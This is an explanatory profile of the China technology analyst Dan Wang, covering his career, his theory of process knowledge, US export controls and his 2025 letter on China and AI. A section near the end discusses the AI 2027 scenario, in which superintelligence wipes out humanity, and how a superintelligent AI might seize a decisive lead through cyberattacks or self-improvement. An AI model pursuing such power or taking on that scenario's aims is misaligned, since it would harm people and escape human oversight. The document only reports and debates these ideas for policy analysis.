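# Dan Wang's career, from technology analyst in China to Hoover Institution fellow

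## Who is Dan Wang, and how did he come to study Chinese technology?

Dan Wang is a Canadian writer and analyst of Chinese technology. As of September 2026, he was a research fellow in the History Lab of the Hoover Institution, a public policy institute at Stanford University, according to Le Grand Continent's *Xi Jinping est en train de bâtir un empire provincial* (2026), an interview with him in Paris. General readers know him for *Breakneck*, his 2025 book comparing China with the United States, and for the long annual letters on his website. People who follow chips and AI policy read him largely because he lived in China from 2017 to 2023, while Washington was tightening export controls to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from the country. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. Wang's job was to follow these restrictions,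 their effects on leading companies, and how fast China was getting better at making semiconductors, according to his biography at PolicyEd, a Hoover website.

Wang's posts since 2017 are easy to date, but Rochester Review (2026), his old university's magazine, gives the order of his earlier jobs without the years. The start dates below for Shopify and Flexport are therefore estimates, based on a student prize he won in 2013 and the magazine's listing of him in the class of 2015.

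| Years | Post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | News assistant in the university communications office, a student job | Rochester, New York |
| 2013 or 2014 | Marketing and communications, Shopify | Toronto |
| About 2015 or 2016 | Content marketing, Flexport | Silicon Valley |
| 2017 to 2023 | Technology analyst, Gavekal Dragonomics | Hong Kong, Beijing, then Shanghai |
| 2023 to 2025 | Visiting scholar and fellow, Paul Tsai China Center, Yale Law School; also a lecturer at Yale | New Haven, Connecticut |
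| 2025 to present | Research fellow, Hoover Institution | Stanford, California |

*Dan Wang on China's Engineering State Versus America's Lawyerly Society* (The Wire China, 2025) gives the three Chinese cities in that order. Wang was in Shanghai by March 2021, when The Wire China published *Dan Wang on China's Subtle Retaliation*, and he left the city in January 2023. He recounts his 2025 move from Yale to Stanford in his *2025 letter*. Rochester Review puts his time in China at seven years, but the dates add up to six, which is also the figure he uses.

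### Upbringing, degree and first jobs

Wang comes from Yunnan, a province in southwestern China. A contributor note at China Books Review gives Toronto as his birthplace, but Wang said in *The Engineering State*, a Liberty + Leadership podcast interview, that his family is from southwestern China and that he emigrated to Toronto with his parents at seven, which may explain the mistake. He said on Freakonomics Radio that he grew up on "China's periphery", and wrote in his *2017 letter* that he grew up in Kunming (Yunnan's capital), Ottawa and Philadelphia. In *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler interview, he said he is critical of both countries because he is an outsider in each, as a southwesterner in China and a Canadian in the United States.

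Wang studied philosophy at the University of Rochester. He, Hoover and the university's magazine all give philosophy alone, though some accounts add economics and put the degree in 2014. By his own count he sat through "four years of econ classes", and the teacher who influenced him most was an economist, Michael Rizzo. Rizzo ran reading groups on Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge that markets use. Rochester Review reports that Wang also found economics blogs through Rizzo, including Tyler Cowen's. Cowen became an influence and years later supplied the praise on the cover of *Breakneck*.

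As a student, well before he had a subject to write about, Wang worked hardest at his writing. Three or four times he retyped a whole *New Yorker* article to see what choices the writer had made, and he copied out a Mahler symphony by hand for the same reason. Larry Arbeiter, his boss in the communications office, nominated him for the 2013 student prize because Wang was good at framing university stories so that the national press picked them up.

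After his third year he dropped out to work for Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops. He did marketing and communications there, earned good money, and thought he might be happy to stay a dropout. The university kept pressing him to return, and he finished the degree with a semester in Freiburg, Germany. He then skipped the graduation ceremony to take a job at Flexport, a Silicon Valley company that arranges freight. He worked in content marketing there, writing articles to attract customers. He also lists the Philadelphia Museum of Art as a former employer, without saying when he worked there. He had no technical training when he began studying chips and batteries, but he had a philosophy degree and had written for two technology companies.

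Wang told Liberty + Leadership that by 2016 so much of Silicon Valley was working on consumer apps and cryptocurrencies that it looked far less ambitious than it had a few decades before. He also drew a good deal from Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder whose Stanford course on startups led to the book *Zero to One*. On his website, Wang recommends both the book and the lecture notes, but he suggests the notes for anyone who will read only one, because the radical ideas are toned down in the book.

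### Two essays from 2017

Thiel appears in both of the essays that Wang later called his best work of 2017. The first, *Violence and the Sacred: College as an incubator of Girardian terror* (Wang, 2017), was published on his website that June. It borrows a theory from René Girard, a French literary critic who taught at Stanford, where Thiel was one of his students. Girard held that people copy their desires from others, which can make them rivals for the same things. Copying someone remote, such as a saint or a dead poet, does no harm because the imitator can't get in that person's way. Equals can get in each other's way, so in his theory the fiercest conflicts break out among people who are most alike.

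Wang thinks the American college is a nearly perfect breeding ground for this. The students are nearly all 18, and few know what they want to do. They have mostly distinguished themselves in contests where one person's gain is another's loss, such as those for test scores, orchestra seats and admission itself. They then take the same introductory classes and compete for the same visible prizes. With nothing outside the group to aim at, they watch each other, and small fights grow until the group makes peace by turning on an outsider. In this account, Thiel saw the same danger as a manager at PayPal and gave each employee a single task, so that nobody had a colleague's work to envy. Wang worries more about government, because if more and more of the people who run the country spend their formative years at such colleges, they may carry the habit of fighting over symbols into office.

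Wang offers very little evidence for all this. He mentions campus "witch hunts" but declines to link to any, saying they are easy to find. He concedes the best objection, that most people remember college fondly, and allows that he may have misread Girard or that Girard may have misread human beings. A reader asked in the comments why anyone needs the theory when students might simply want status. Wang answered that a person who wants status still has to learn from others what confers it. In a reply the same month, *Violence and the sacred on campus*, the writer Jake Seliger (2017) agreed that colleges are homogeneous but thought that this kind of conflict stays within a fairly small group, mostly activists. If he is right, the worry about the governing class holds only if that small group goes on to govern, and Wang gives no reason to think it will.

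The second essay, *Definite Optimism As Human Capital* (Wang, 2017), dates from August and is much closer to his later subject. "Definite optimism" is Thiel's phrase. The British investor Matt Clifford summarised it at the time as the belief that the future will be better and that people can build it by forming a vision and taking risks (Clifford, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*). Wang, however, writes that the vision need not be cheerful; people just need a clear idea of how the technological future will differ from the present.

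Anton Howes, who studies the inventors of Britain's industrial revolution, found that people often fail to innovate because it never occurs to them to do so. Wang infers from this that a country doesn't have a fixed capacity to invent that only needs good policy to release it. Economists already count education as "human capital", the skills that make a workforce productive, and he wants them to count imagination and hope as well. He thinks imagination comes partly from science fiction and partly from factories.

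US manufacturing employment peaked at nearly 20 million in 1979 and had fallen to a little over 12 million when Wang wrote. As fewer people make things, he argues, each generation is further removed from the knowledge of how to make them. A country that gives up even low-value manufacturing, he says, loses its workers' tacit knowledge, and with it some of its ability to come up with the next big invention and scale it up. He asks whether rich countries are going through their own "premature deindustrialization," a term economists normally use for poor countries whose factories stop hiring before the country has grown rich. He also doubts that the service jobs replacing factory work are much of an improvement, since many of them exist to cancel each other out, as when rival companies hire competing advertising agencies or opposing lawyers.

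Wang's argument is weak where it links factory jobs to invention. His own figures show that American manufacturing output was higher in 2017 than ever before, though only slightly above its level before the 2008 crash. The country was making as much as before with far fewer workers, so his argument holds only if losing those workers matters in itself. He is honest in saying he "predicts" that it will, but he offers no test. Economists he asked about the idea cited comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain by specialising in what they do relatively well. He found this unsatisfying but didn't quite refute it. One commenter raised the harder case of the Soviet Union, which had plenty of people with the technical knowledge Wang prizes but did worse than the West at turning it into prosperity.

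The essay already outlines much of what Wang became known for. The tacit knowledge of factory workers is what he later calls process knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by making things and that blueprints do not capture. The paired lawyers anticipate the "lawyerly society", his later name for the United States, and he had already asked in the June essay what sort of schooling a country's rulers get. China appears briefly and in a good light. He cites a recruiter who found young Chinese workers "fearless" about changing jobs while their Japanese counterparts clung to stability, and he offers the hypothesis that schools that stuff children with facts, as in China and France, might have some merit. He does not discuss the damage that a state of engineers can do to its own people, which is half the argument of *Breakneck*, or chips as a matter of national security. The essay is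 surprising for a product of Hayek reading groups, because he defends one benefit of industrial policy and argues that the lasting fear recessions leave behind weakens the Austrian school's view of them as healthy corrections. Wang remarked at the end of the year that he did not often write "from the left". The essay was his most read piece of 2017.

### The decision to go

Wang was already living in Hong Kong when he wrote the first essay, and he described the second as a comment on how his perspective had changed since he left New York for Asia. Both essays are therefore evidence of what he thought after the move. The evidence for why he moved is what he and one friend remember.

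By his own account, Wang was disappointed with Silicon Valley around the time he learned of Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to dominate ten industries of the future, including electric vehicles. The plan seemed to him more ambitious than another payments app. According to Freakonomics Radio, his freelance writing at the time, including an article about Chinese drones for the news site Vox, led to the offer from Gavekal Dragonomics, which sells research on China's economy mainly to investors.

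While considering the Gavekal job, Wang asked Noah Smith, an economics writer, over lunch whether it would be a good career move. In the introduction to an interview on his blog (Noahpinion (2023), in *Dan Wang, China specialist*), Smith recalls answering with "an unequivocal 'Yes'". He puts the lunch seven years before the interview, which makes it 2016. This is Smith's own account, given after his advice had turned out well.

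At the time, many people doubted that China could innovate, or build better cars than the Germans and Japanese. Wang has given differing accounts of his own view. On Freakonomics Radio in 2025, he said he had felt that China was going to build all the cars. In 2023, he told Noahpinion that people had still been sceptical about Chinese electric cars as recently as five years before, around 2018, and that he "wasn't too confident" himself, though he had already moved to China by then. The 2023 account is less flattering and probably the better guide, and it suggests that he went to China with a good question and no settled answer. He told Statecraft's *Leninist technocracy with grand opera* that he arrived at the start of 2017, just as Donald Trump was taking office. His assignment was Made in China 2025.

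## What did he do as a technology analyst in China?

Throughout his six years in China, Wang worked for Gavekal Dragonomics, a research firm that Arthur Kroeber founded in 2002. Kroeber had spent the previous 15 years as a financial journalist in China and South Asia, according to the 21st Century China Center's university profile, *Arthur Kroeber*. Since 2007 the firm has belonged to Gavekal, a financial services group that also manages money. Subscribers get two or three notes a week on China, occasional books of charts, and longer "Deep China" reports on slower trends, according to Gavekal's *Research* page. Gavekal's *Our services* reports that the group's research now goes to 900 institutional clients in 50 countries and is meant to help them decide what to invest in.

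Former journalists run the China team. Andrew Batson, who manages it from Beijing, was China economics correspondent for *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Gavekal. The firm combines reporting on the ground with official statistics. Analysts develop their own ideas, and the firm tells clients when its analysts disagree. Besides chips and export controls, Wang covered clean energy technology and the behaviour of multinationals in China. Gavekal says he was in regular contact with policymakers and corporate executives, and he told The Wire China in 2021 that talking to multinationals was a considerable part of the job. Biographies usually call him a "technology analyst", as China Books Review does, while his own website says only that he "covered technology" at Gavekal. Publicity sometimes calls him "chief technology analyst", but Gavekal's biography does not give him that title.

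Wang wrote his most detailed work for paying clients, and most of it stayed private. In 2023, Noahpinion hoped that he would now publish the kind of industrial policy analysis he used to keep for private research. His public work from those years consists of essays and letters on his website, columns for Bloomberg Opinion, and interviews. His notes to investors may have contained better or worse forecasts than those he made in public.

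### Process knowledge

Studying chips helped Wang refine what he had written in 2017 about factory workers' know-how. In the summer of 2018 he published *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, a second attempt at his essay on optimism, which he had come to find "oblique and meandering". He divides technology into three forms: tools, explicit instructions such as blueprints and patents, and process knowledge. In a kitchen these would be the pans, the recipe and the experience of cooking. Someone with excellent pans and a detailed recipe but no experience will still cook badly at first.

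In a chip plant, process knowledge includes how to store the silicon wafers, how to enter a clean room, and how much current to use at each stage. Wang writes that any company with enough money can buy the machines, and that blueprints are hard to follow without experience. He therefore thinks that know-how comes first, since skilled people produce new tools and patents but not the reverse. He also supports his old worry about closed factories with a new example, that the United States makes few advanced factory robots or machine tools. The best suppliers are in Japan, Germany and Switzerland, where engineers still see a lot of factories.

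Wang takes up two serious objections. The first is that Germany, his model country, has also lost manufacturing workers. He answers that it lost them in low-value industries such as textiles while adding them in chemicals, cars and machinery, and that German output had passed its level before the 2008 recession while American output had not. The second is Willy Shih's argument that modern machines contain most of the know-how, so a buyer gets it with the machine. Wang replies that only a few countries make advanced chips or aircraft, although anyone with the money can buy the equipment. That is suggestive, but countries differ in many other ways, and he admits that process knowledge is hard to measure because it is in people's heads. This makes the theory difficult to test, since an analyst can credit almost any industrial success to process knowledge after the fact.

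Although he worked for an investment research firm, Wang blames investors and financial analysts for much of the damage. He says they reward companies for cutting staff because they can measure wages but not know-how. Technology Liberation Front's *The definition of technology matters for tech policy and growth* (2018) recommended the essay to policymakers within weeks.

The essay hardly mentions China, but Wang made the connection in his *2019 letter*, arguing that because Chinese workers make most of the world's goods, they must be doing most of the world's learning. He cites the iPhone. Apple trained about a million workers a year in China, and even if most of them learned little, a few thousand engineers became the world's best at assembling electronics. By one academic estimate, China's share of the value added in each phone rose from 4% to 25% over a decade. Wang's hypothesis was that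 Chinese workers would learn to replicate the mostly foreign equipment they used and go on to make final products that were just as good. He called the case "theoretical and a priori" and listed ways it could fail. For instance, the workers might not understand the machines well enough to copy them, or labour might stay so cheap that nobody would invest in advanced robots.

### Sanctions and domestic suppliers

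By then the trade war dominated Wang's work. The United States and China had put tariffs on each other's goods, and Washington had begun to cut off individual Chinese companies from American technology. These restrictions nearly bankrupted ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, and crippled the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua. Huawei, a much larger maker of phones and network equipment, survived with heavy losses. Wang took these cases as the clearest evidence that China's technology rested on "fragile foundations". He thought most Chinese firms were adding a thin layer of innovation on top of American components, above all chips.

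He also thought that the sanctions would eventually help Chinese chipmakers, an argument he made most fully to The Wire China in March 2021. Beijing had long wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese components, but the companies wanted the best components on the market, which were mostly American. State pressure had produced poor results in chips and aviation. Once Washington had shown how easily it could cut off supplies, private companies had their own reason to find other suppliers. Chinese chipmakers would then gain rich and demanding customers. Wang compared Huawei to NASA in the 1960s, which helped to create the American chip industry by buying chips for their performance with little regard for cost.

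The argument depends on China having companies that need a lot of chips, and Wang explained why it now had them. Twenty years earlier, much of its electronics industry consisted of Taiwanese firms assembling computers, and they had no reason to try inferior Chinese parts. By 2021, Chinese brands sold about 40% of the world's smartphones. He concluded that American policy now mattered more to the industry than Made in China 2025, the plan he had gone to China to study.

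His evidence was mostly what companies told him. One said that American political decisions had become as unpredictable as major earthquakes and had the same effect on supply chains. Wang conceded that the shift was very slow, that not every business wanted it, and that some orders were going to European and other Asian suppliers. Statistics don't easily settle the matter either. In *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* (Ding, 2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns that indicators of self-reliance are unusually ambiguous, partly because of a widening "gray zone" between domestic and foreign companies. Wang's account of the incentives is convincing, but it is much less clear how much new business Chinese suppliers won because of the sanctions.

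In October 2022 the United States went further and restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Wang had said in 2019 that such measures could work "only in the short term", because no country keeps a key technology to itself forever. Britain once banned the export of its textile machinery, but American firms got the designs by hiring people who had memorised them.

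### The crackdown on internet companies

Wang wrote in 2019 that he found it "bizarre" that the world treated consumer internet services as the highest form of technology. He thought it plausible that Facebook and Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, were bad for technological progress on balance, because their apps waste people's time and their salaries draw clever engineers away from chips and materials science. He argued that a country isn't a technological leader just because millions of its people order dinner by phone.

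In 2021 the Chinese government barred online tutoring firms from making a profit, restricted video games and brought antimonopoly cases against the big internet platforms. Newspapers called this a "tech crackdown". Wang rejected the phrase in his *2021 letter*, pointing out that the state had done nothing to hurt semiconductors or renewable energy and was giving both tax breaks. He thought the main purpose was a mixture of helping smaller firms and imposing political control on large ones. He also expected the measures to redirect talent, and had some sympathy with that. He rejected the phrase again in *The Importance of Specifics*, an interview with Body (2022), though he acknowledged that internet platforms had been useful in the pandemic and had brought small manufacturers new customers.

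Wang provides the best argument against his own ranking of industries. He notes that gamers' demand for better graphics led to better graphics processors, which led to better machine learning. Spending on video games, a frivolous industry, therefore funded a serious one. A planner who had suppressed video games in 1995 to help the chip industry would have harmed it considerably.

He was also too relaxed about what the campaign showed about the government. He saw that it might frighten entrepreneurs, but thought that it alone would not end China's dynamism and that the leadership still had the stamina for reform.

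### Zero-Covid and the limits of the view from Shanghai

Events the next year undermined that judgement. Under its zero-Covid policy, China tried to stamp out every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, and in April and May 2022 it confined Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes or residential compounds for about eight weeks. In his *2022 letter*, Wang corrects the previous one, writing that he had not sufficiently appreciated that a state willing to "casually decapitate" the tutoring industry would also be willing to bring catastrophe on whole cities.

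By his own account, Wang was not in Shanghai for the lockdown. Within an hour of the announcement he had booked a flight, and he left for Yunnan, where a trip of a few days turned into several months. His description of people running out of food therefore comes from friends. He was back in Shanghai that November for the protests against Covid controls, but he went to bed before the first one got going and found little to see when he went to look the next afternoon.

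Few other people could check what he saw. The Chinese government had expelled most American journalists in March 2020, and Wang says it stopped publishing some inconvenient data. An analyst who lived in China and talked to companies therefore became more valuable to readers abroad. In February 2022, censors blocked his website in China.

He had good access to business executives, who could tell him how a new American rule was changing their companies' orders long before the change showed up in trade figures. They were less able to predict the future, and what they told him in early 2021, though perhaps honest, was a poor guide to the next two years. That March, multinationals more often than not told him that they were expanding production in China. After the lockdown and Beijing's embrace of Russia, many were pausing investment, and some had begun moving production for export to Vietnam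 and India.

His experience of the country was also lopsided. He told The China Project in *Urban design, 'cultural stunting,' and tech regulation in China* (2022) that he had lived in its three most developed regions and couldn't really speak about perhaps 15 or 20 others. A reviewer of *Breakneck* in American Affairs observed that he relies more on anecdote and narrative than on statistics. This is partly deliberate, since Wang thinks that patent counts and research spending are poor measures of what a country can make, and that economists trust poorly measured figures too much. He has a point, but his readers have to rely on his judgement about which anecdotes are typical. His clients' interests probably mattered too. Investors pay to know which companies and industries will do well, and an analyst who studies that question all day can easily see more of a country's successful firms than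 of the people who suffer for that success.

### How his judgements have held up

The 2019 hypothesis about tooling is his most testable public claim, and the part about final products has held up very well. In 2023 he told Noahpinion that China had caught up with the West on nearly all manufactured goods outside chips and aviation. Soft Machines' *What makes a manufacturing superpower?* gives a similar list, describing China as nearly supreme in consumer electronics, telecoms equipment and electric cars and completely dominant in solar cells, and likewise credits process knowledge.

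The forecast about the tools themselves has a mixed record. It held in solar power, where Wang cites an estimate from Bloomberg's energy researchers that China owns 90% of the supply chain, in which he includes the tools for making the panels. It had not held in chips by 2023, when he said China was even further behind on the tools than on the chips. In his *2025 letter*, Wang quotes the old hypothesis and says it has moved closer to the consensus view. This is fair for cars and solar panels but too generous for chipmaking equipment.

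Even where Wang was right about the outcome, he may have been wrong about the cause. In *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives most of the credit to subsidies and state coordination. It argues that state support creates too many producers, which cut prices to survive, and that the survivors, such as the carmaker BYD, are formidable abroad. Wang partly agrees. In a 2023 passage reproduced in 88 Bar's *Innovating through manufacturing, the China way*, he wrote that Chinese solar firms were "goosed by subsidies" as well as helped by skilled labour. His best evidence that learning mattered is the battery industry. Making a battery takes about ten steps with a perfect handoff at each. He says Chinese firms learned to do this in the electronics supply chain before electric cars took off, so the subsidies helped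 them build on a skill they already had.

In March 2021, Wang estimated that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was around five years behind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world, and called this the most generous estimate. In 2023, he said that China was "at best 10 years behind" in making advanced logic chips, the kind that run phones and computers. The second estimate is double the first, though both were optimistic, and he didn't explain the change, so neither is safe to quote as a measurement. The October 2022 US export controls may have made him more pessimistic, or the numbers may always have been rough.

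He has consistently judged China weak in aviation. He classed it with chips as a failure in 2021, and in 2023 said that China's rival to Airbus and Boeing was years late and depended on Western engines and electronics. His explanation by then was that China does well where the science is mature and the difficulty lies in manufacturing, and badly where a product combines several sciences at the frontier, as chips and aircraft do. This refinement is sensible, but it weakens the argument of the 2018 essay, which used chips as the prime example of know-how mattering most. In his 2025 letter, he still named chips and aviation as the two fields where China was "substantially behind the west".

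He was slower to recognize China's progress in AI. In 2023 he was puzzled that Chinese firms had so many researchers but had released no popular text or image generators. "Now where are the results?" he asked. Two years later he wrote that China trailed the United States in AI, "but not by years", and that customers abroad were using its freely downloadable models.

Wang forecast that export controls would work only in the short term. Seven years after Washington nearly put ZTE out of business, he was describing a Chinese chip industry that was expanding "gingerly" under American restrictions. His theory that people learn by using the best machines suggests one reason catching up might take so long, since a country that can't buy the machines also loses the practice. But he noted in 2021 that Chinese chipmakers had failed to catch up even when they could buy most of the leading tools, so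 the controls can't explain the whole gap.

He never said how long the short term was, and in the 2025 letter he acknowledges that the case for the controls depends on this. Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley believe that the first country to build a superintelligent AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. If they are right, Wang writes, it hardly matters that the controls push China to develop its own chips, because the contest will be over before those chips are any good. He doubts this, since Chinese labs are close enough to follow any American breakthrough. But his case against the controls now depends on that doubt at least as much as on what he learned about factories.

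## What did he do at Yale, and what is his role at Hoover?

Wang moved to the United States in 2023. According to Gavekal, he was on research leave from the firm to be a visiting scholar at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. Later biographies list him as a fellow of the center and a former Gavekal analyst, so he eventually left the firm.

The center works on Chinese law and US-China relations, but not everyone there is a lawyer. Yangyang Cheng, one of its fellows, is a physicist who worked on the Large Hadron Collider for over a decade and now studies Chinese science and technology, according to the Computer History Museum's *Yangyang Cheng*. Wang wrote *Breakneck* at the center, according to The Wire China. In its acknowledgements, he thanks Paul Gewirtz, the professor who arranged the post, for a place to think about China at some distance from both Beijing and Washington.

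Wang was also a lecturer at Yale's MacMillan Center for International and Area Studies, according to his Hoover profile. None of his biographies mentions a course he taught, and in the acknowledgements he thanks the center for having "generously named" him a lecturer, so the title may have involved little teaching.

At Yale Law School, Wang wrote a book in which he complained that lawyers run America. He has since joked that everyone who wants to be president seems to have to go through the school.

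### Hoover and the History Lab

Wang had moved to Stanford by June 13, 2025, when ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, listed him as a research fellow at Hoover's History Lab. In *About Our Fellows*, the Hoover Institution says its research centres on free markets, limited government and individual freedom. Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, directs the institution. Stephen Kotkin, a historian of the Soviet Union and biographer of Stalin, runs the History Lab. He says its purpose is to use history to address today's policy problems, including those in science and technology. According to Hoover, the lab's members range from senior scholars to undergraduates with their own research projects.

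Kotkin recruited Wang because of the annual letters. In the Hoover Institution's *Breakneck* (2025), the transcript of an October book talk, he recalls reading them "voraciously" before he met Wang and deciding, "that's our guy". He liked that Wang reported what he had seen and worked out what it meant as he went along, without starting from a fixed opinion. Hoover also contributed to Wang's book *Breakneck*, which he wrote at Yale. About a year before the talk, Kotkin hosted a workshop where scholars discussed the manuscript.

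Hoover hired Wang for his first-hand observation of China, which is hard to continue from California. By the time of the talk, he had been back in the United States for nearly three years. In his 2025 letter, the first he wrote from Hoover, he observes San Francisco more closely than any other place.

As a research fellow at Hoover, Wang is a resident scholar but not a Stanford professor. Research fellows are a separate category from senior fellows, who most closely resemble university faculty, according to Stanford Magazine's *A Hoover Handbook*. Peers vet the senior fellows, Hoover's director and Stanford's president approve them, and two-thirds also hold tenure in a Stanford department. The Hoover Institution says its fellows write for national publications, testify to congressional committees and advise political leaders. The essays and talks that Wang used to fit around his work for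 Gavekal's clients are therefore now his job. On his website in August 2026, Wang still listed the fellowship as his current post and gave Palo Alto and Ann Arbor, Michigan, as his homes.

### "The Real China Model"

A week before *Breakneck* came out in August 2025, Wang published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Arthur Kroeber, his former boss. In *The Real China Model*, Wang and Kroeber (2025) try to explain why Made in China 2025 worked as well as it did. They think government money worked because China had also built what they call deep infrastructure, meaning the physical systems and human skills that every industry can draw on. The usual explanation in Washington is that Beijing picked some industries, subsidised them and helped companies to steal or copy foreign technology. Wang and Kroeber accept that this happened, and put government support at one to two percent of GDP a year.

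Some of this is transport. China's expressway network is twice as long as the American interstate system, and the country has more high-speed track than the rest of the world combined. The state also connected nearly the whole population to a censored internet, where companies such as Alibaba and Tencent grew.

The electricity grid matters more to the argument. China now generates more electricity than the United States and the European Union combined. Electricity supplies nearly 30% of the energy China uses, compared with 22% in the United States, and Chinese electricity use is growing by about 6% a year, ten times the American rate. Wang and Kroeber concede that nobody planned this. Officials were trying to end power shortages in industrial zones and free the railways from hauling coal. Because this success was unplanned, it is harder to copy than the word "model" suggests.

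The last part is an industrial workforce of more than 70 million people and its process knowledge. A worker in Shenzhen might assemble iPhones one year, Huawei phones the next, and then drones or car batteries. The argument extends Wang's 2018 theory by adding the power grid.

Wang says the essay grew out of a comparison between Xiaomi and Apple. Xiaomi was best known for cheap phones and rice cookers when its founder, Lei Jun, announced in 2021 that it would put $10 billion into electric cars. It made its first car in 2024, and a year later one of its models set the electric car record at the Nürburgring, a difficult German racetrack. Apple was worth about $600 billion when it considered making a car in 2014, and it gave up ten years later. Wang and Kroeber say Xiaomi succeeded because it could call on battery makers, electronics suppliers and experienced workers, while Apple had nothing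 comparable at home.

This can't be the whole explanation. Apple already had its phones made in China and could in principle have made a car there too, as Tesla does. The comparison also covers only one pair of companies. By the essay's count, the number of Chinese electric car makers fell from 57 to 49 in about three years, so access to the same grid and suppliers did not keep all of them in business.

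Wang and Kroeber also describe the system's drawbacks in the essay. Beijing has put over $100 billion into chips since 2014, and some of the projects were frauds. Chinese solar companies dominate their industry but make almost no money from it. The government overregulates services, which employ most urban workers, so jobs are scarce and people are reluctant to spend. Wang and Kroeber expect slow growth as a result, but they don't expect it to stop China's technological progress, because Beijing cares more about self-sufficiency than growth. They call the success of American export controls "mixed at best", noting that Huawei's revenue had recovered to its 2019 level.

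They advise Washington to spend less effort on slowing China down and more on power plants, transmission lines and battery storage. They also want easier permits, an end to Trump's tariffs, and immigration rules that let companies hire the best people from anywhere, since much of the process knowledge America needs is now abroad. Easier permits would suit Hoover's belief in limited government, but "state-led investments" would suit it less.

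*The Dark Side of China's Success*, a critical reply to the essay, accepts that China has built impressive industrial capacity but objects that Wang and Kroeber overlook how it did so. It argues that an authoritarian state gave migrant workers fewer rights than other citizens and let employers profit from this, so China's process knowledge came with enormous social harm. This is a good objection even if you care only about what America should do. If the know-how depended on millions of people who had little choice about their work, better power lines will not reproduce it. Wang and Kroeber say that a rich country shouldn't try to compete on cheap labour, but they don't explain how it would get the same practice without it.

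### The AI argument in the 2025 letter

The essay calls cheap electricity a crucial advantage in AI. Wang wrote about the subject at length four months later in his 2025 letter, after returning to the Bay Area, where, he writes, "AI dictates everything".

"I am not a skeptic of AI," he writes, but the way people in Silicon Valley talk about it bewilders him. At one party, someone told him not to worry about manufacturing anymore because AI would solve it. He thinks that people who expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, within a year or two stop caring about problems that will take five or ten years. His main example is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027 and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity in 2030. Wang's letter mistakenly puts the extinction a decade after 2027. He can't see why the scenario's five authors put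 2027 in the title when their median forecast was later.

He found all this easier to understand once he learned the term "decisive strategic advantage". He says a superintelligence might give its owner such an advantage by crippling an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or by improving itself until nobody could catch up. He doubts that anyone will gain such a lead, mainly because he has watched Chinese companies and expects them to follow any American superintelligence closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

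He then lists China's advantages, starting with people. A large share of the world's AI researchers took their degrees at Chinese universities. Many prefer to work in America, where the pay can be ten times higher and they have better access to computing power. But some may go home because of Trump's immigration policy, or because they find Shanghai safer or more fun, or miss their mothers. Wang recalls Qian Xuesen, a Caltech professor whom the United States deported early in the Cold War and who then built missiles for China. The story shows what one person can do, but Wang gives no figures for how many researchers are leaving now. He draws a suitably modest conclusion, that he is "reluctant to believe" America's advantage in talent will last.

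His case on electricity is stronger. China's generating capacity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times America's in 2024. Capacity overstates China's lead, because China is building so much solar power and panels produce nothing at night, but the trend is the same for electricity actually generated. He writes that the United States has done a superb job of building data centers but has not prepared enough for the other bottlenecks.

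The last advantage is in putting AI to use. Wang thinks American labs have no serious plan for spreading the technology through society, which would take legal reform and a lot of political work. The Communist Party specialises in such campaigns and has set targets for deploying AI, though he advises taking the numbers "seriously and not literally". Chinese companies have been more interested in putting AI into robots and production lines than in building superintelligence. He suspects Americans, who mostly work in services, may use AI to produce more slide decks and lawsuits, while China could use it to make more electronics, drones and munitions.

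For these reasons he prefers to talk about how to "win the AI future" rather than a race, which would imply a finish line he doesn't see. He says that to win, America needs more electricity, more factories, and companies and workers who know how to use AI. Otherwise China might do better once computing power is no longer the main limit.

### Is he right that there will be no decisive lead?

People who expect a short contest can point to the same condition. Computing power, where America is strongest, is the bottleneck now. China's power plants and factories will matter little if somebody wins before something else becomes the bottleneck.

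They can also question whether being a few months behind is as good as it sounds. If AI systems took over AI research and made a year's worth of progress every month, a lab six months behind would be six years behind at the old pace, and the leader might have time to use that lead before anyone caught up. Wang mentions the idea that an AI could turn into a superintelligence within weeks or hours, and he expects Chinese labs to catch up only if the advantage is not "decisive immediately".

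Wang's knowledge of Chinese industry is useful for judging what would happen after an AI improved itself, but not how fast it might do so. A superintelligence might design better weapons, but someone would have to build them, and China has the factories. Those factories would not help against a cyberattack, which can be launched without any. Wang mentions drones and munitions but doesn't develop the point about manufacturing.

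The comparison with the bomb also has problems. Sam Roggeveen, who runs the international security program at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends the letter in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* but points out that the Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen concludes that whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon more important than the bomb, and on whether America and China are already in a struggle for survival. Wang expects their competition to last for "years and decades", so the comparison suits his view of the rivalry, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks their situation is closer to that of 1942.

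His factual claim, that China is behind "but not by years", still held in December 2026. The best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest publicly released American models. The leading American labs also had better models that they had not released, so the real gap may have been wider. The claim in the letter has held up better than the one in *The Real China Model*, which put Chinese language models "at most, six months" behind, with the gap "steadily shrinking". By the time he wrote the letter, Wang said only that Chinese labs were sometimes a bit closer and sometimes a bit further away. This doesn't settle the argument about a decisive lead, because the two sides disagree about what a gap of some months means.

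### The September 2026 interview

In September 2026 Wang met two interviewers from Le Grand Continent, a French magazine about international politics, at the Café de Flore in Paris. They present him as more pessimistic about China than before, still surprisingly optimistic about Trump's America, and worried that Europe is sliding towards a "mausoleum economy". The interview's headline translates as "Xi Jinping is building a provincial empire".

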